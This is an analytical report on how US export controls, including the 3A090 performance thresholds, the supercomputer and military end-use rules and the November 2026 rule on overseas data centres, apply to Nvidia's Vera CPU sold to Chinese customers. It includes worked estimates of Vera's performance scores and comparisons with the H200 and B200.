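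Far fewer chips reached Chinese customers, at least at first. Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's Hopper family in the quarter to 25 October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On 17 November Kress told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping them. The company didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The US licensing policy was still in place, so a change in the 3A090 test can't be the reason.

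The B200 has no comparable way to get approval. A presumption of denial is weaker than a ban because BIS could still approve an application, but Trump's exclusion of Blackwell makes that unlikely. Nvidia has also had little reason to apply for a licence while it can sell its newest chips elsewhere.

### Changes up to December 2026

BIS has amended 3A090 since publishing the full text in February 2025, but the amendments don't appear to change the calculation. Most of them concern Note 1, which requires chip factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a unless they have acceptable evidence that it doesn't. This is meant to stop them from unknowingly making restricted accelerators for someone else. In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved a deadline in that note to 31 December. The presumption doesn't apply to Nvidia when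 it sells its own finished chips, because it knows their scores.

A larger change came on 19 November 2026, when BIS's new rule on overseas data centres took effect. It tightened Note 1 and formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era measure that BIS had never enforced. The Diffusion Rule had added a worldwide licence requirement for 3A090.a chips, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) described how more targeted controls replaced it. Shipments to China still need a licence because that requirement predates the Diffusion Rule.

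The November rule probably didn't change the TPP or density thresholds. Neither Holland & Knight nor National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) mentions a change, and both would probably have reported one because it would affect every AI chip exporter. The Commerce Department was also still citing the January policy as the basis for its H200 licences on the day the rule took effect, when the House committee published its figures.

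Congress may soon tighten the policy through Mast's AI Overwatch Act. The bill would require a licence to export chips above one performance threshold and ban exports to countries of concern above a higher one. Congress could also block individual licences by joint resolution. Mast's committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December the leaders of the relevant committees had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Neither chamber had yet voted on the final package, but the defence bill has passed every year for half a century, so the measure has a good chance of becoming law. If it passes with a ban that covers Blackwell, BIS could no longer approve a B200 for China, and a future president couldn't restore that power without Congress.

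## Whether the Vera CPU reaches the same thresholds

Vera probably falls well below the 3A090 thresholds. The lowest TPP that can bring a chip under that control is 1,600, and Vera's is about 950, based on Nvidia's published specifications and an assumed clock speed of 3.5 GHz. This is an estimate because Nvidia's main technical documents don't give the clock speed or die area, but those figures would have to be very surprising to change the conclusion. The TPP matters because 3A090 apparently doesn't exempt CPUs.

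### Whether 3A090 applies to CPUs

BIS attached to 3A090 a list of the kinds of chip it had in mind. The list includes GPUs, tensor processing units (Google's AI accelerators) and chips designed for one specific task, but not general-purpose processors such as CPUs. BIS named general-purpose processors in 3A991.p, the part of the lower control that covers a much broader range of less powerful chips. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, inferred that BIS either didn't mean to control CPUs as AI chips or didn't expect any to reach the thresholds for years.

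The list doesn't name CPUs, but it only gives examples. The 2025 text from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units" and a high enough score, and a CPU core is a digital processing unit. A lawyer could still argue that BIS left CPUs out deliberately, since it evidently knew how to name them, but CSET concluded that a CPU over the thresholds needs a licence whatever BIS intended.

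CSET's study appears to date from 2024, since it treats products that reached volume production that year as new. It analysed more than 900 AI chip products, including CPUs with features that speed up AI work, and gave priority to those with a TPP of 1,600 or more. It found 17 CPUs that the controls seemed to cover. Tesla's D1 and three versions of Tachyum's Prodigy might need a full licence for China. The other 13, all Intel Xeon data-centre CPUs, seemed to qualify for the Notified Advanced Computing exception, which requires the exporter to notify BIS before shipping.

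The D1 is an odd member of that group, because Tesla designed it to train neural networks. The Xeons are a better precedent for Vera because they are ordinary server CPUs that Vera competes with. They score highly because each core contains a block of circuitry, which Intel calls Advanced Matrix Extensions, that multiplies tables of numbers. Each block can do 2,048 operations on 8-bit numbers per clock cycle. Intel's largest fifth-generation Xeon has 64 cores, so with all of them running at 2.9 GHz it does about 380 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 3,000.

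That chip's classification also depends on which clock speed is used. Intel sells it with a base speed of 1.9 GHz, which it can sustain under heavy load, and a boost speed of 2.9 GHz when all the cores are active. At the base speed, its TPP is about 2,000. It has roughly 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, so it falls under 3A090.b at the boost speed and outside both paragraphs at the base speed. The rule calls for the theoretical maximum, which favours the boost speed, and CSET used that where it could. But CSET also said that BIS hadn't settled which speed to use for CPUs, and asked BIS to publish a standard.

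There are reasonable arguments for and against BIS controlling such CPUs, and CSET didn't firmly take either side. It pointed out that exempting them would give China more chips for running AI models, and might free its scarce accelerators for training new ones. Alibaba Cloud was already advertising Xeons as an alternative to accelerators for running models. But controls on the fastest CPUs could make Chinese buyers worry about losing access to American processors in general and switch to domestic ones, which would cost US companies revenue and speed up their Chinese competitors. BIS may have given guidance since CSET's analysis, but press reports in June 2026 still treated Vera's status under the rules as unclear.

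### Calculating the score

Vera's 88 cores use Nvidia's Olympus design. Each core has six vector units, which apply one instruction to several numbers at once. Each unit is 128 bits wide, so it can hold two 64-bit numbers or sixteen 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's June 2026 Vera datasheet lists the same six units and support for FP8, an 8-bit number format common in AI.

A unit might not be able to run every kind of instruction at full speed, so the number of units alone isn't enough to calculate a score. Nvidia's *Olympus CPU Core Software Optimization Guide* (2025), written for programmers, fills this gap with tables of how many instructions of each type a core can start per clock cycle. For 64-bit multiply-adds the figure is six, so all six units can work on them at once. At an assumed 3.5 GHz, the calculation is:

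88 cores × 6 units × 2 numbers × 3.5 billion cycles = 3.7 trillion multiply-adds a second

TPP = 2 × 3.7 × 64 = about 470

Switching to shorter numbers doesn't raise this score by itself, because a 128-bit unit can process eight times as many 8-bit numbers as 64-bit numbers, but the TPP formula multiplies the rate by 8 instead of 64.

Matrix instructions are the exception, because they use each number more than once. Arm's 8-bit matrix instruction multiplies a table of two rows and eight columns by one of eight rows and two columns. The result has four entries, each needing eight multiply-adds, which makes 32. Without the matrix instruction, the same unit would do 16. Nvidia's guide lists six of these instructions per cycle too, so they double the score:

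88 cores × 6 units × 32 multiply-adds × 3.5 billion cycles = 59 trillion multiply-adds a second

TPP = 2 × 59 × 8 = about 950

Vera's 16-bit matrix instructions give the same score because they do half as many multiply-adds at twice the bit length. The rule uses a chip's highest score, which for Vera is about 950.

A very cautious exporter might also count each core's two ordinary multipliers, which handle one pair of 64-bit numbers at a time, because the rule adds up all the processing units on a chip. That would bring Vera's total to about 1,030. The 176 threads that Nvidia advertises don't raise this total, because two threads share each core's vector units and each gets about half the throughput when both are busy.

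### How wrong the estimate could be

The table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others unchanged, for Vera to reach a TPP of 1,600.

| Input | Value used | Value needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 3.5 GHz (assumed) | 5.9 GHz |
| Cores | 88 | 149 |
| Vector units per core | 6 | 11 |
| 8-bit multiply-adds per matrix instruction | 32 | 55 |

Nvidia has published how many cores and vector units Vera has, and ServeTheHome's *Diving Deeper on NVIDIA's Vera CPU* (2026) gives the same figures in its account of Nvidia's July white paper. The remaining possible sources of error are the clock speed and the matrix instructions.

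A clock speed of 3.5 GHz is ordinary for a large server CPU. AMD's EPYC 9575F, which Nvidia has described as a high-frequency chip, reaches 5.0 GHz. Even at 5.0 GHz, Vera would score only about 1,350. Nvidia also has little reason to run Vera that fast. On its developer blog, Nvidia says Vera relies on doing more work per cycle, while x86 server CPUs often rely on higher clock speeds. Running 88 large cores at 5.9 GHz would be extraordinary, especially within Vera's 450-watt power limit.

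An unexpected matrix unit would matter most, because one like Intel's could take Vera over 1,600 at an ordinary clock speed. An Intel core with that unit does about five times as many 8-bit operations per cycle as an Olympus core. Arm has an optional design for such units, the Scalable Matrix Extension, but Nvidia's guide has no section on it. The guide is an early version from August 2025, so Nvidia could in principle have added a matrix unit later. But the 2026 datasheet lists only the vector units, as does the white paper text in GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera CPU Architecture*. Nvidia is marketing Vera as a chip for AI, so it would almost certainly advertise a matrix unit if Vera had one.

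The margin may not last beyond Vera. Its predecessor, Grace, has 72 cores with four vector units each. Vera's score is about 1.8 times Grace's, assuming the same clock speed and that Grace's units handle matrix instructions at the same rate. Another increase of that size would take Nvidia's next CPU to about 1,700. 3A090 still wouldn't necessarily cover it, because coverage at that level also depends on performance density.

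### Die area and density

Performance density doesn't affect how the export rules treat a chip with a TPP below 1,600. Estimating it for Vera is still useful because it shows how much room for error the TPP estimate has.

Nvidia said at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 that Vera needed more silicon than a single die could provide, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera CPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Chipmaking machines can print only about 858 square millimetres at once, so Nvidia kept all the cores on one die and moved the memory and input/output circuits to five others. Those five count towards the applicable die area if they use non-planar transistors, as fast modern chips generally do.

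Nvidia gave no die areas, but a photo caption in the GamesBeat article says Vera has 144 billion transistors. At 200 million transistors per square millimetre, a high density for a real chip, those transistors would occupy 720 square millimetres. A TPP of 950 would then give a performance density of about 1.3. If all six dies count and their total area exceeds 858 square millimetres, the performance density is below 1.1.

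A 720-square-millimetre chip would not fall under 3A090 even with a TPP of 1,600. Between 1,600 and 2,400, 3A090 applies only at a density of 3.2 or more, which a chip of that size doesn't reach until its TPP is about 2,300. Vera would have to run at 8.5 GHz to get there, and no commercial server CPU comes close to that speed. A TPP of 1,600 would be enough for 3A090 to apply only if the chip's area were 500 square millimetres or less. The 8.5 GHz figure is less certain than the 5.9 GHz one because the transistor count comes from a single caption, but both speeds are far out of reach.

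| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Performance density | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera (at an assumed 3.5 GHz) | About 59 trillion | About 950 | About 1.3 | Probably outside 3A090 |
| H200 | About 989 trillion | About 15,800 | About 19 | 3A090.a |
| B200 | About 2,250 trillion | About 36,000 | At least 21 | 3A090.a |

The H200 scores about 17 times as high as Vera, and the B200 about 38 times. These ratios also suggest that leaving Vera uncontrolled would do little to undermine the controls on accelerators. Nvidia sells a rack of 256 Veras with a combined score of about 242,000, which roughly 15 H200s would match. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the rack's price at about $10 million, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Vera CPU is its side door back into China*. Fifteen H200s cost a small fraction of that. A Chinese company might buy Veras to run the software that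 surrounds an AI model, but they would be terrible value for doing the model's own arithmetic.

That comparison leaves out memory speed, which is not part of the 3A090.a or .b thresholds. Vera can move 1.2 terabytes a second to and from its memory, a quarter of the H200's 4.8, so its disadvantage in running a large model would be smaller than its TPP suggests.

### Two Veras on one board

Nvidia sells Vera in servers with one or two CPUs, and at least one Chinese cloud company planned to test the two-CPU version. A fast link lets the two CPUs work as a single system. If BIS treated them as one chip, their combined score would be about 1,900.

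Two Veras in one machine probably wouldn't be counted together, because the 3A090 limits apply to each integrated circuit separately, and each Vera is its own integrated circuit in its own package. The six dies inside one Vera are counted together, since they share a package and form a single product. For complete machines, BIS uses a companion code, 4A090, which applies if any chip inside meets the 3A090 limits. It doesn't require the exporter to add the chips' scores together.

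BIS does ask for such a total in one place, the licence application. In the August 2026 copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, it tells applicants to calculate an aggregate TPP for each item by adding the TPP of every integrated circuit in it. But this step comes after the exporter has established that the item needs a licence. If anything, it supports the view that each chip has its own score, since the total is the sum of those scores.

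Counting the pair as one chip would probably make no difference. The die area would double along with the TPP, so the density would stay at about 1.3, too low for a chip with a TPP of 1,900 to be controlled. The pair would come under 3A090.b only if it counted as one chip, its TPP reached 2,400 and its density reached 1.6. Reaching both thresholds would take a clock speed of about 4.4 GHz, on the same area estimate. That is high for a CPU of Vera's size but conceivable, so the two-CPU server is the standalone version closest to being controlled.

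### Vera with Rubin GPUs

When Nvidia puts Vera on a board with two Rubin GPUs, 4A090 covers the whole board and any computer that contains it, because each Rubin is far above the 3A090.a threshold. Nvidia's NVL72 system, for example, has 36 Veras and 72 Rubins, and the Rubins alone make the entire rack subject to a licence.

The control depends on what is in the product Nvidia ships, so the same Vera CPU can be controlled in one product but not in another. If Nvidia shipped the CPUs and GPUs separately, the Veras might not need a licence, but the Rubin GPUs would still be barred.

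The standalone Vera keeps NVLink-C2C, the link that would connect it to a Rubin GPU. The link carries up to 1.8 terabytes a second, but it doesn't affect Vera's classification because 3A090 dropped link speed as a criterion in 2023.

The storage and security versions of Vera add a networking chip that Nvidia also has to classify, so clearing the CPU alone doesn't automatically clear every product Nvidia sells without a GPU.

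### The presumption for advanced logic chips

Note 1 to 3A090, which BIS added in January 2025, sets a presumption that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a. The note covers roughly every processor made with a 16-nanometre or newer process, including Vera and the chips in ordinary phones, so it seems at first to put Vera in 3A090.a regardless of its score.

The chip factories and packaging companies that have to apply the note may not be able to tell easily what a customer's chip is for. A Chinese company could order through an intermediary and describe an AI accelerator as something harmless. BIS had earlier told factories to investigate designs with both high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive type common in accelerators, and more than 50 billion transistors. CSET warned that this would miss CPUs, which rarely use such memory. Vera, for example, has far more than 50 billion transistors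 but uses the type of memory found in phones and laptops.

Under the 2025 presumption, a factory now needs evidence that a chip isn't controlled. BIS accepts, for example, a statement from a trusted packaging company that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, with somewhat higher limits in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory. Phone chips can qualify this way, but Vera can't because it has several times too many transistors.

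The other way to avoid the presumption of control depends on who designed the chip. BIS published a list of approved designers, mostly large American companies, whose own classification a factory may accept. BIS presumably trusts them because they have compliance departments and a lot to lose by lying. Nvidia is on the list, so the factory that makes Vera can rely on Nvidia's calculation. A chip with the same specifications from a designer not on the list would face the presumption.

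A designer's approval removes the presumption but doesn't exempt its chips from the thresholds. Nvidia is also the approved designer of the H200, which still needs a licence because its score is too high.

### What Nvidia and BIS have disclosed

Exporters normally classify their own products, so Nvidia can decide without asking anyone that Vera falls outside 3A090, or it can request a formal ruling from BIS. Neither step has to produce a public document. Nvidia's datasheet for Vera doesn't include an export code.

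In June 2026 The Next Web, drawing on a Reuters report, said it remained unclear whether Nvidia would need an export licence for a CPU as advanced as Vera. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers China early access to Vera CPUs* described US limits on server CPUs as far lighter than those on accelerators. That is true in general, but CSET's 13 Xeons show that it can't be assumed for every model.

Nvidia's dealings with Chinese customers suggest that it doesn't expect to need a licence under 3A090 to sell them Vera. Three people told Reuters that Nvidia was already taking orders from these customers in June and telling them that deliveries could start as soon as August. It would probably not have offered such a short wait if it expected to have to apply for a licence first. The customers planned to use their first Veras in data centres outside China, but 3A090 also applies to Chinese-headquartered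 companies abroad, so this doesn't weaken the inference much. The inference still relies on a second-hand report of a sales pitch.

The most likely classification for standalone Vera is 3A991.p, which doesn't require a licence for export to China unless the buyer or the use is restricted. Nvidia might instead use one of the encryption codes, 5A002 or 5A992, since Vera has built-in encryption features. The thresholds would still apply, because in 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security added versions of those codes for products that also meet the 3A090 limits.

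If Vera turned out to exceed a threshold, Nvidia would have a fairly easy remedy. CSET expected American companies to respond to controls on CPUs by disabling the instructions that raise the score. Intel, for other reasons, disabled a set of vector instructions in its 2021 Alder Lake chips, at first through internal software and later by physically altering the chip. Disabling Vera's matrix instructions would halve its TPP to about 470. The chip would lose some speed on AI arithmetic, but it would still run web browsers, compilers and other ordinary programs, which are the main reason to buy it, just as fast.

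## Other US rules that can block a Vera sale

A standalone Vera probably doesn't need a licence based on its specifications, but BIS also controls exports based on who the buyer is, what they will use the product for and how large a system it will be part of. These controls apply even to chips far below the 3A090 thresholds. They could stop a sale to Huawei, a supplier of the Chinese military or a very large computing site in China, but they shouldn't stop Nvidia from selling a few thousand Veras to an ordinary Chinese cloud company. BIS can also impose a new licence requirement just by sending Nvidia a letter.

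### Restricted buyers

The Entity List names companies and institutions that BIS considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to supply most of the Chinese organisations on it with anything the export regulations cover, including ordinary laptop chips. Huawei has been on the list since 2019 and Inspur, one of the world's largest server makers, since 2023. Cloud companies often buy finished servers from a manufacturer, and Nvidia would need a licence to supply Inspur with Vera processors even if the final customer were unrestricted.

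Intel, for example, had a licence to supply CPUs for Huawei's laptops. In April 2024 Huawei launched a laptop with a new Intel chip, and several Republican members of Congress complained. The Commerce Department revoked the licence on 7 May, along with one that Qualcomm held. Intel's chip was an ordinary laptop CPU, so its performance had little to do with the decision. After the revocation, Intel told investors that its revenue for the quarter would be below the midpoint of its forecast of $12.5 billion to $13.5 billion.

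Two other rules cover military buyers. The first applies to a long list of mostly ordinary goods, such as bearings, cameras and marine boilers. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744*, an August 2026 copy of the list, includes 3A991, the most likely code for Vera, and 5A992, one of the encryption codes Nvidia might use instead. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, Nvidia needs a licence if it knows that a Vera is even partly for military use in China. It also needs one to supply a Chinese military user anywhere in the world.

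The second rule covers microprocessors that can do 5 gigaflops (billion floating-point operations a second) or more and handle at least 32 bits at a time. eCFR's *Restrictions on certain exports, reexports and transfers (in-country) of microprocessors*, the government's online text, sets a presumption of denial for military users and uses in China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) traced this control to January 2003, when 5 gigaflops was still fast. At the 3.5 GHz assumed for Vera's score, Vera does about 7,400 gigaflops at 64 bits, and even one of its 88 cores does 84. Almost every modern server CPU exceeds the limit, so whether the rule restricts a sale depends only on the buyer and the use.

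Under the microprocessor rule, military users include the armed forces, the national police, intelligence agencies and anyone whose activities are intended to support military uses. That last group is hard to identify when the buyer is a cloud company with thousands of customers. Alibaba and Tencent are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military links. The listing doesn't settle whether either company is a military user, but BIS would expect a careful exporter to look into it. "Knowledge" in these rules includes being aware that something is highly probable, and an exporter can't escape a rule by avoiding the facts.

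### When Veras add up to a supercomputer

BIS introduced its supercomputer control in October 2022, together with the first limits on AI chips. It requires a licence for chips and computers that the exporter knows will go into a supercomputer in China, including many products that otherwise need none. *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, section 744.23) lists the chip codes covered as 3A001, 3A991, 4A994, 5A002, 5A004 and 5A992. These include all the likely classifications for a standalone Vera, so Nvidia couldn't avoid the rule by classifying Vera under an encryption code.

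In the regulations of August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security still defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical maximum of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit calculations, or 200 in 32-bit calculations, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion floating-point operations a second. The volume limit equals 400 racks of 104 cubic feet each, standing on 6,400 square feet of floor.

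At the assumed 3.5 GHz, Vera does about 3.7 trillion 64-bit multiply-adds a second, or 7.4 trillion operations, since each counts as two. Reaching the 100-petaflop limit would therefore take about 13,500 Veras, or 53 of Nvidia's 256-chip racks. The 32-bit test gives the same number, because Vera's speed and the limit are both twice as high at 32 bits. Reuters' *Nvidia begins Vera CPU sales pitch to Chinese clients* (2026) reported a SemiAnalysis estimate of about $10 million a rack, which would put the system's cost at about $530 million. The table shows how the result changes with clock speed.

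| Clock speed | 64-bit speed of one Vera | Veras needed | Racks of 256 | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 GHz | 6.3 teraflops | 15,800 | 62 | $620 million |
| 3.5 GHz | 7.4 teraflops | 13,500 | 53 | $530 million |
| 4.0 GHz | 8.4 teraflops | 11,800 | 47 | $470 million |
| 5.0 GHz | 10.6 teraflops | 9,500 | 37 | $370 million |

The 53 racks would fit easily, since they take up about an eighth of the volume before allowing for aisles. Few buyers would need that many soon. One Chinese cloud company planned to test just over 300 servers with two Veras each, which would provide about 4.4 petaflops. But half a billion dollars is not much for a large cloud company that decides to run its AI agents on Vera. It is also a tenth to a quarter of yearly Vera sales to China, which the rough estimates above put at $2 billion to $5.4 billion, so a few large projects could make up much of the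 market.

The limit applies to the whole system, whoever made its other chips. An H200 does about 67 trillion operations a second at 64 bits, so about 1,500 of them count as a supercomputer even without any Veras. Tencent alone received approval for 150,000 H200s. The rule also covers chips for operating, maintaining or repairing an existing supercomputer. If Tencent built a cluster of 1,500 H200s, Nvidia would need a licence to supply even one Vera for it.

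Some Chinese sites may have passed the limit before the H200 approvals. In April 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that Tencent had installed H20s, a weaker Nvidia accelerator, in a facility "very likely in breach" of the supercomputer rule. It thought the system that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used to train V3 probably broke the rule too, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The institute was campaigning for a ban on the H20. Still, anyone selling Veras to those companies would have to ask where the chips were going.

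It's less clear when a group of CPUs counts as one system. The regulations define a system as equipment that operates together to perform a function, and a note describes a typical supercomputer as having thousands of closely coupled cores. A cluster simulating the weather fits that description well, but ten thousand servers that each run a separate agent's web browser don't, even if they share a building and a network. A cloud company could reasonably argue that those servers aren't a supercomputer, but the definition is based on theoretical capacity, and BIS might answer that the same machines could later run one large job.

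A buyer with a big enough building could also stay under the limit by spacing out its racks so that any 41,600 cubic feet holds fewer than 53 Vera racks. Moving some of them upstairs wouldn't be enough, because the volume includes empty floor space and adjacent floors. The spacing would be awkward for a scientific machine that needs short cables, but it would matter much less for agents that work independently.

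Chinese applicants face a presumption of denial under the supercomputer rule, with no licence exception. A Vera going into a covered cluster would therefore face a presumption of denial, even though the much more powerful H200, which already needs a licence under 3A090, can get case-by-case review for the same cluster. Nvidia's one promising argument would be that an unrestricted foreign product performs the same function as Vera, since BIS reviews such applications case by case. That argument is easier to make for a general-purpose CPU than for an H200.

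Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan, and US export rules don't automatically cover everything made abroad. But in 2022 BIS extended its supercomputer restriction to foreign-made chips produced with American technology, and it had already done something similar with its Huawei restriction. Shipping Veras directly from Taiwan therefore wouldn't get around either restriction.

### Limits on whole computers

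An older control, 4A003, covers powerful computers whatever their use. It relies on a measure called adjusted peak performance, which counts 64-bit operations and multiplies a vector processor's speed by 0.9 and any other processor's by 0.3. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explained that the government wanted to distinguish vector systems, which it considered much more valuable for national security, from other machines.

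Vera has vector units but doesn't count as a vector processor under this rule, because the definition requires registers that each hold at least 64 numbers and Vera's hold two 64-bit numbers. One Vera therefore scores about 2.2 weighted teraflops, and a two-CPU server about 4.4.

BIS has repeatedly raised the 4A003 limit as computers have become faster. The limit was 29 weighted teraflops in the late 2010s and 70 in more recent versions, and the server is far below both. The server would normally fall under 4A994, the lower computer code, which is subject to the supercomputer rule. A server with even one Vera also exceeds 0.5 weighted teraflops, the level at which the military rule covers 4A994 computers.

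If BIS treated a full rack's 256 CPUs as one computer, the rack would score about 570 weighted teraflops, above the limit of 70, and would need a licence under 4A003. That seems unlikely, because the formula combines processors that share memory but leaves out machines that communicate over an ordinary network. Nvidia still has to pay attention to how it connects the CPUs, because 32 Veras sharing memory would exceed the limit.

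### Letters to individual companies

BIS can also require a licence by telling a company that it needs one. Section 744.23 lets BIS do this when it sees an unacceptable risk that a product will be used in a supercomputer or for another restricted purpose. A senior official can give the notice orally, and a letter follows within two working days. BIS doesn't have to publish the letter, invite comments or change the chip's classification. The two military rules give BIS similar powers.

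BIS used such a notice against Intel's server CPUs in August 2014, when the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to supply certain supercomputer projects through Inspur. Intel applied and the department refused, though the refusal didn't become public until April 2015. In February 2015 BIS put China's National University of Defense Technology and several supercomputing centres on the Entity List, saying it believed the university's Tianhe-2 supercomputer and an earlier machine were used in work on nuclear explosives. Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer, had 32,000 Intel Xeon CPUs and 48,000 Xeon Phi coprocessors, Intel chips that added arithmetic power.

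Tianhe-2's theoretical maximum was about 55 petaflops at 64 bits. About 7,400 Veras, or 29 racks, would match that. Tianhe-2 would be too slow to count as a supercomputer under today's rule. BIS didn't need a general threshold to stop the sale, because it had a named project and a specific concern about its use.

The H20 is a more recent warning for Nvidia that a chip can need a licence even if 3A090 doesn't cover it. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a TPP of about 2,370 and a performance density of about 2.9, both just low enough to avoid 3A090. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the chip needed a licence, and five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. According to Nvidia's filing, the government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia announced a charge of $5.5 billion for chips and commitments it could no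 longer use as planned. In July the government said it would grant licences.

Read literally, that letter might also cover Vera. Nvidia said in its filing that the letter applied to other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Vera's memory bandwidth is 1.2 terabytes a second, against the H20's 4, but its NVLink-C2C link carries 1.8 terabytes a second, twice as much as the H20's link to other GPUs. But BIS may have meant only links between accelerators, or may since have withdrawn or narrowed the requirement. Nvidia's offer of early deliveries to Chinese customers suggests it doesn't think the letter covers Vera.

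BIS could send a new letter about Vera at any time, but it has less reason to than it had with the H20. The H20 was attractive for running large AI models because of its fast memory, which the 3A090 score did not measure. Used in place of an accelerator, Vera is slow at both arithmetic and memory access. BIS would be more likely to target a particular customer or project that worried US officials, as with Tianhe-2.

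### Data centres outside China

The supercomputer rule applies to machines in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, so it doesn't restrict a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia. BIS closed part of that gap for accelerators with its November 2026 rule. Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips had been renting them abroad, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that this made Southeast Asian countries leading importers of American AI chips.

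The new section, 744.24, requires a licence to supply advanced computing items to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The requirement still applies if intermediaries are involved or the capacity is split across linked sites. National Law Review (2026) explained that if a data centre starts renting to Chinese companies after the chips arrive, its owner or operator has to get permission for the change. A site that already gave Chinese companies access above the 12 million TPP threshold has 90 days, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

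The rule covers 4A090 computers, 3A090 chips other than high-bandwidth memory, and items under closely related codes, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A standalone Vera is probably none of these, so an operator in Malaysia could fill a data centre with Veras and rent them all to Alibaba without a licence under this rule. The table shows how many of each product it takes to reach 12 million TPP.

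| Product | Covered by the November rule? | TPP | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | Yes | About 15,800 | About 760 |
| B200 | Yes | About 36,000 | About 330 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | Yes | About 14.4 million | 1 |
| Rack of 256 standalone Veras | Probably not | About 242,000 | About 50, if it were covered |

The figure for the Vera Rubin rack is Nvidia's advertised 3.6 million trillion 4-bit operations a second, multiplied by four. Nvidia's lower figure for training would give about 10 million TPP, and the second rack would then exceed the limit. Either way, a data centre can offer Chinese customers very little Vera Rubin capacity before the rule applies. The 36 Veras in each rack contribute about 0.2% of the rack's total.

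Buying the chips separately would change which of them need a licence. Suppose an operator installed 1,000 H200s and 10,000 standalone Veras for a Chinese customer. The H200s would total 15.8 million TPP and need a licence, but the Veras wouldn't need one just because they were installed at the same site. With 700 H200s, totalling about 11.1 million TPP, whether the H200s needed a licence would depend on whether BIS also counted the Veras towards the total. If it did, 1,000 Veras would be enough to take the site over the limit.

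The rule may still reduce demand for Veras abroad. An AI agent works better if its CPU is close to the accelerator that runs its model. A Chinese company that can't rent enough GPUs in Malaysia has less reason to put Veras there. It could connect them to a model running elsewhere, but every exchange between the model and its tools would take longer.

Under the same rule, most exports of covered chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, as do many to the United Arab Emirates. These requirements don't apply to standalone Veras either. The main exemption for Chinese customers covers commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. Holland & Knight noted that the operator must file a report and can't use the computing power for anything else, so the exemption doesn't cover AI agents.

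BIS's authority to regulate rented computing power is in dispute. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service wasn't subject to the export regulations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) pointed out that BIS had also supported a bill to give it that authority, apparently because it thought it needed one. BIS now argues that its 2023 rule already restricted some of these arrangements. A successful court challenge would help companies that rent out GPUs but wouldn't directly affect Vera.

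On 30 November Nvidia said it was implementing the rule and supported legislation to give it a firmer legal basis, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. It also said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its tracking tool, which covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

### Whether to control CPUs for AI

BIS could decide to treat capable CPUs like accelerators, partly to stop China from running AI models on CPUs. CSET explained that a CPU can avoid some of the delay of moving data to and from an accelerator and is easier to program. Naver, a South Korean cloud company, was replacing Nvidia GPUs with Intel Xeons for some AI applications. If Chinese companies did this with Vera, they could use the freed accelerators to train new models.

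The effect would probably be small. The lowest estimate of Nvidia's sales, $2 billion a year, amounts to at most about 100,000 Veras, since SemiAnalysis put the price of one at well over $20,000 before discounts. Even if all of them only ran AI models, they would have the arithmetic speed of about 6,000 H200s or the memory bandwidth of 25,000. That is 0.7% to 3% of the accelerators that the US approved for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Using Veras this way could free up accelerators in China, but the same money would buy much more computing power if spent on accelerators.

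A better argument for controls is that Vera could help China get more out of the accelerators it has, including Huawei's. AI companies now need large numbers of CPUs to run the trials in reinforcement learning, and if the CPUs are too slow, expensive accelerators can sit idle waiting for the results. CSET's study predates this need, and CSET knew of CPUs being used mainly to run finished models, not to train them. CPUs are also scarce. Reuters reported that Intel had told Chinese customers to expect waits of up to six months for server CPUs, so Veras would add capacity that they might not get quickly elsewhere.

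It would be hard to write a rule that covers those CPUs without covering others. Rene Haas, chief executive of the British chip designer Arm, said in Reuters' *Arm Holdings CEO says US would have difficulty banning AI CPU chip exports to China* that it would be nearly impossible to set suitable performance and memory limits. "They would have to limit everything," he said. Haas has a direct interest, because Vera uses Arm's technology and Arm had just announced the Chinese company ByteDance as a customer for its own AI-focused CPU.

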